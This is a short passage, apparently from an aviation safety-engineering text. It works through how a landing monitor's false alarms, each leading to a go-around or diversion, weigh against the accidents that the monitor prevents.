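Even a monitor that gets no credit in the safety argument can cause accidents. The one in this example raises about 5,000 false alarms in a million landings, and each leads to a second approach or a diversion. It prevents more accidents than it causes only if fewer than about one in 900 of these manoeuvres ends in an equally serious accident. An aircraft with plenty of battery should easily stay below that limit. If a fence reduced the component's dangerous misses to one in 50 million landings, the limit would be about one in 900,000, and the operator would need good evidence that breaking off a landing is that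 safe.
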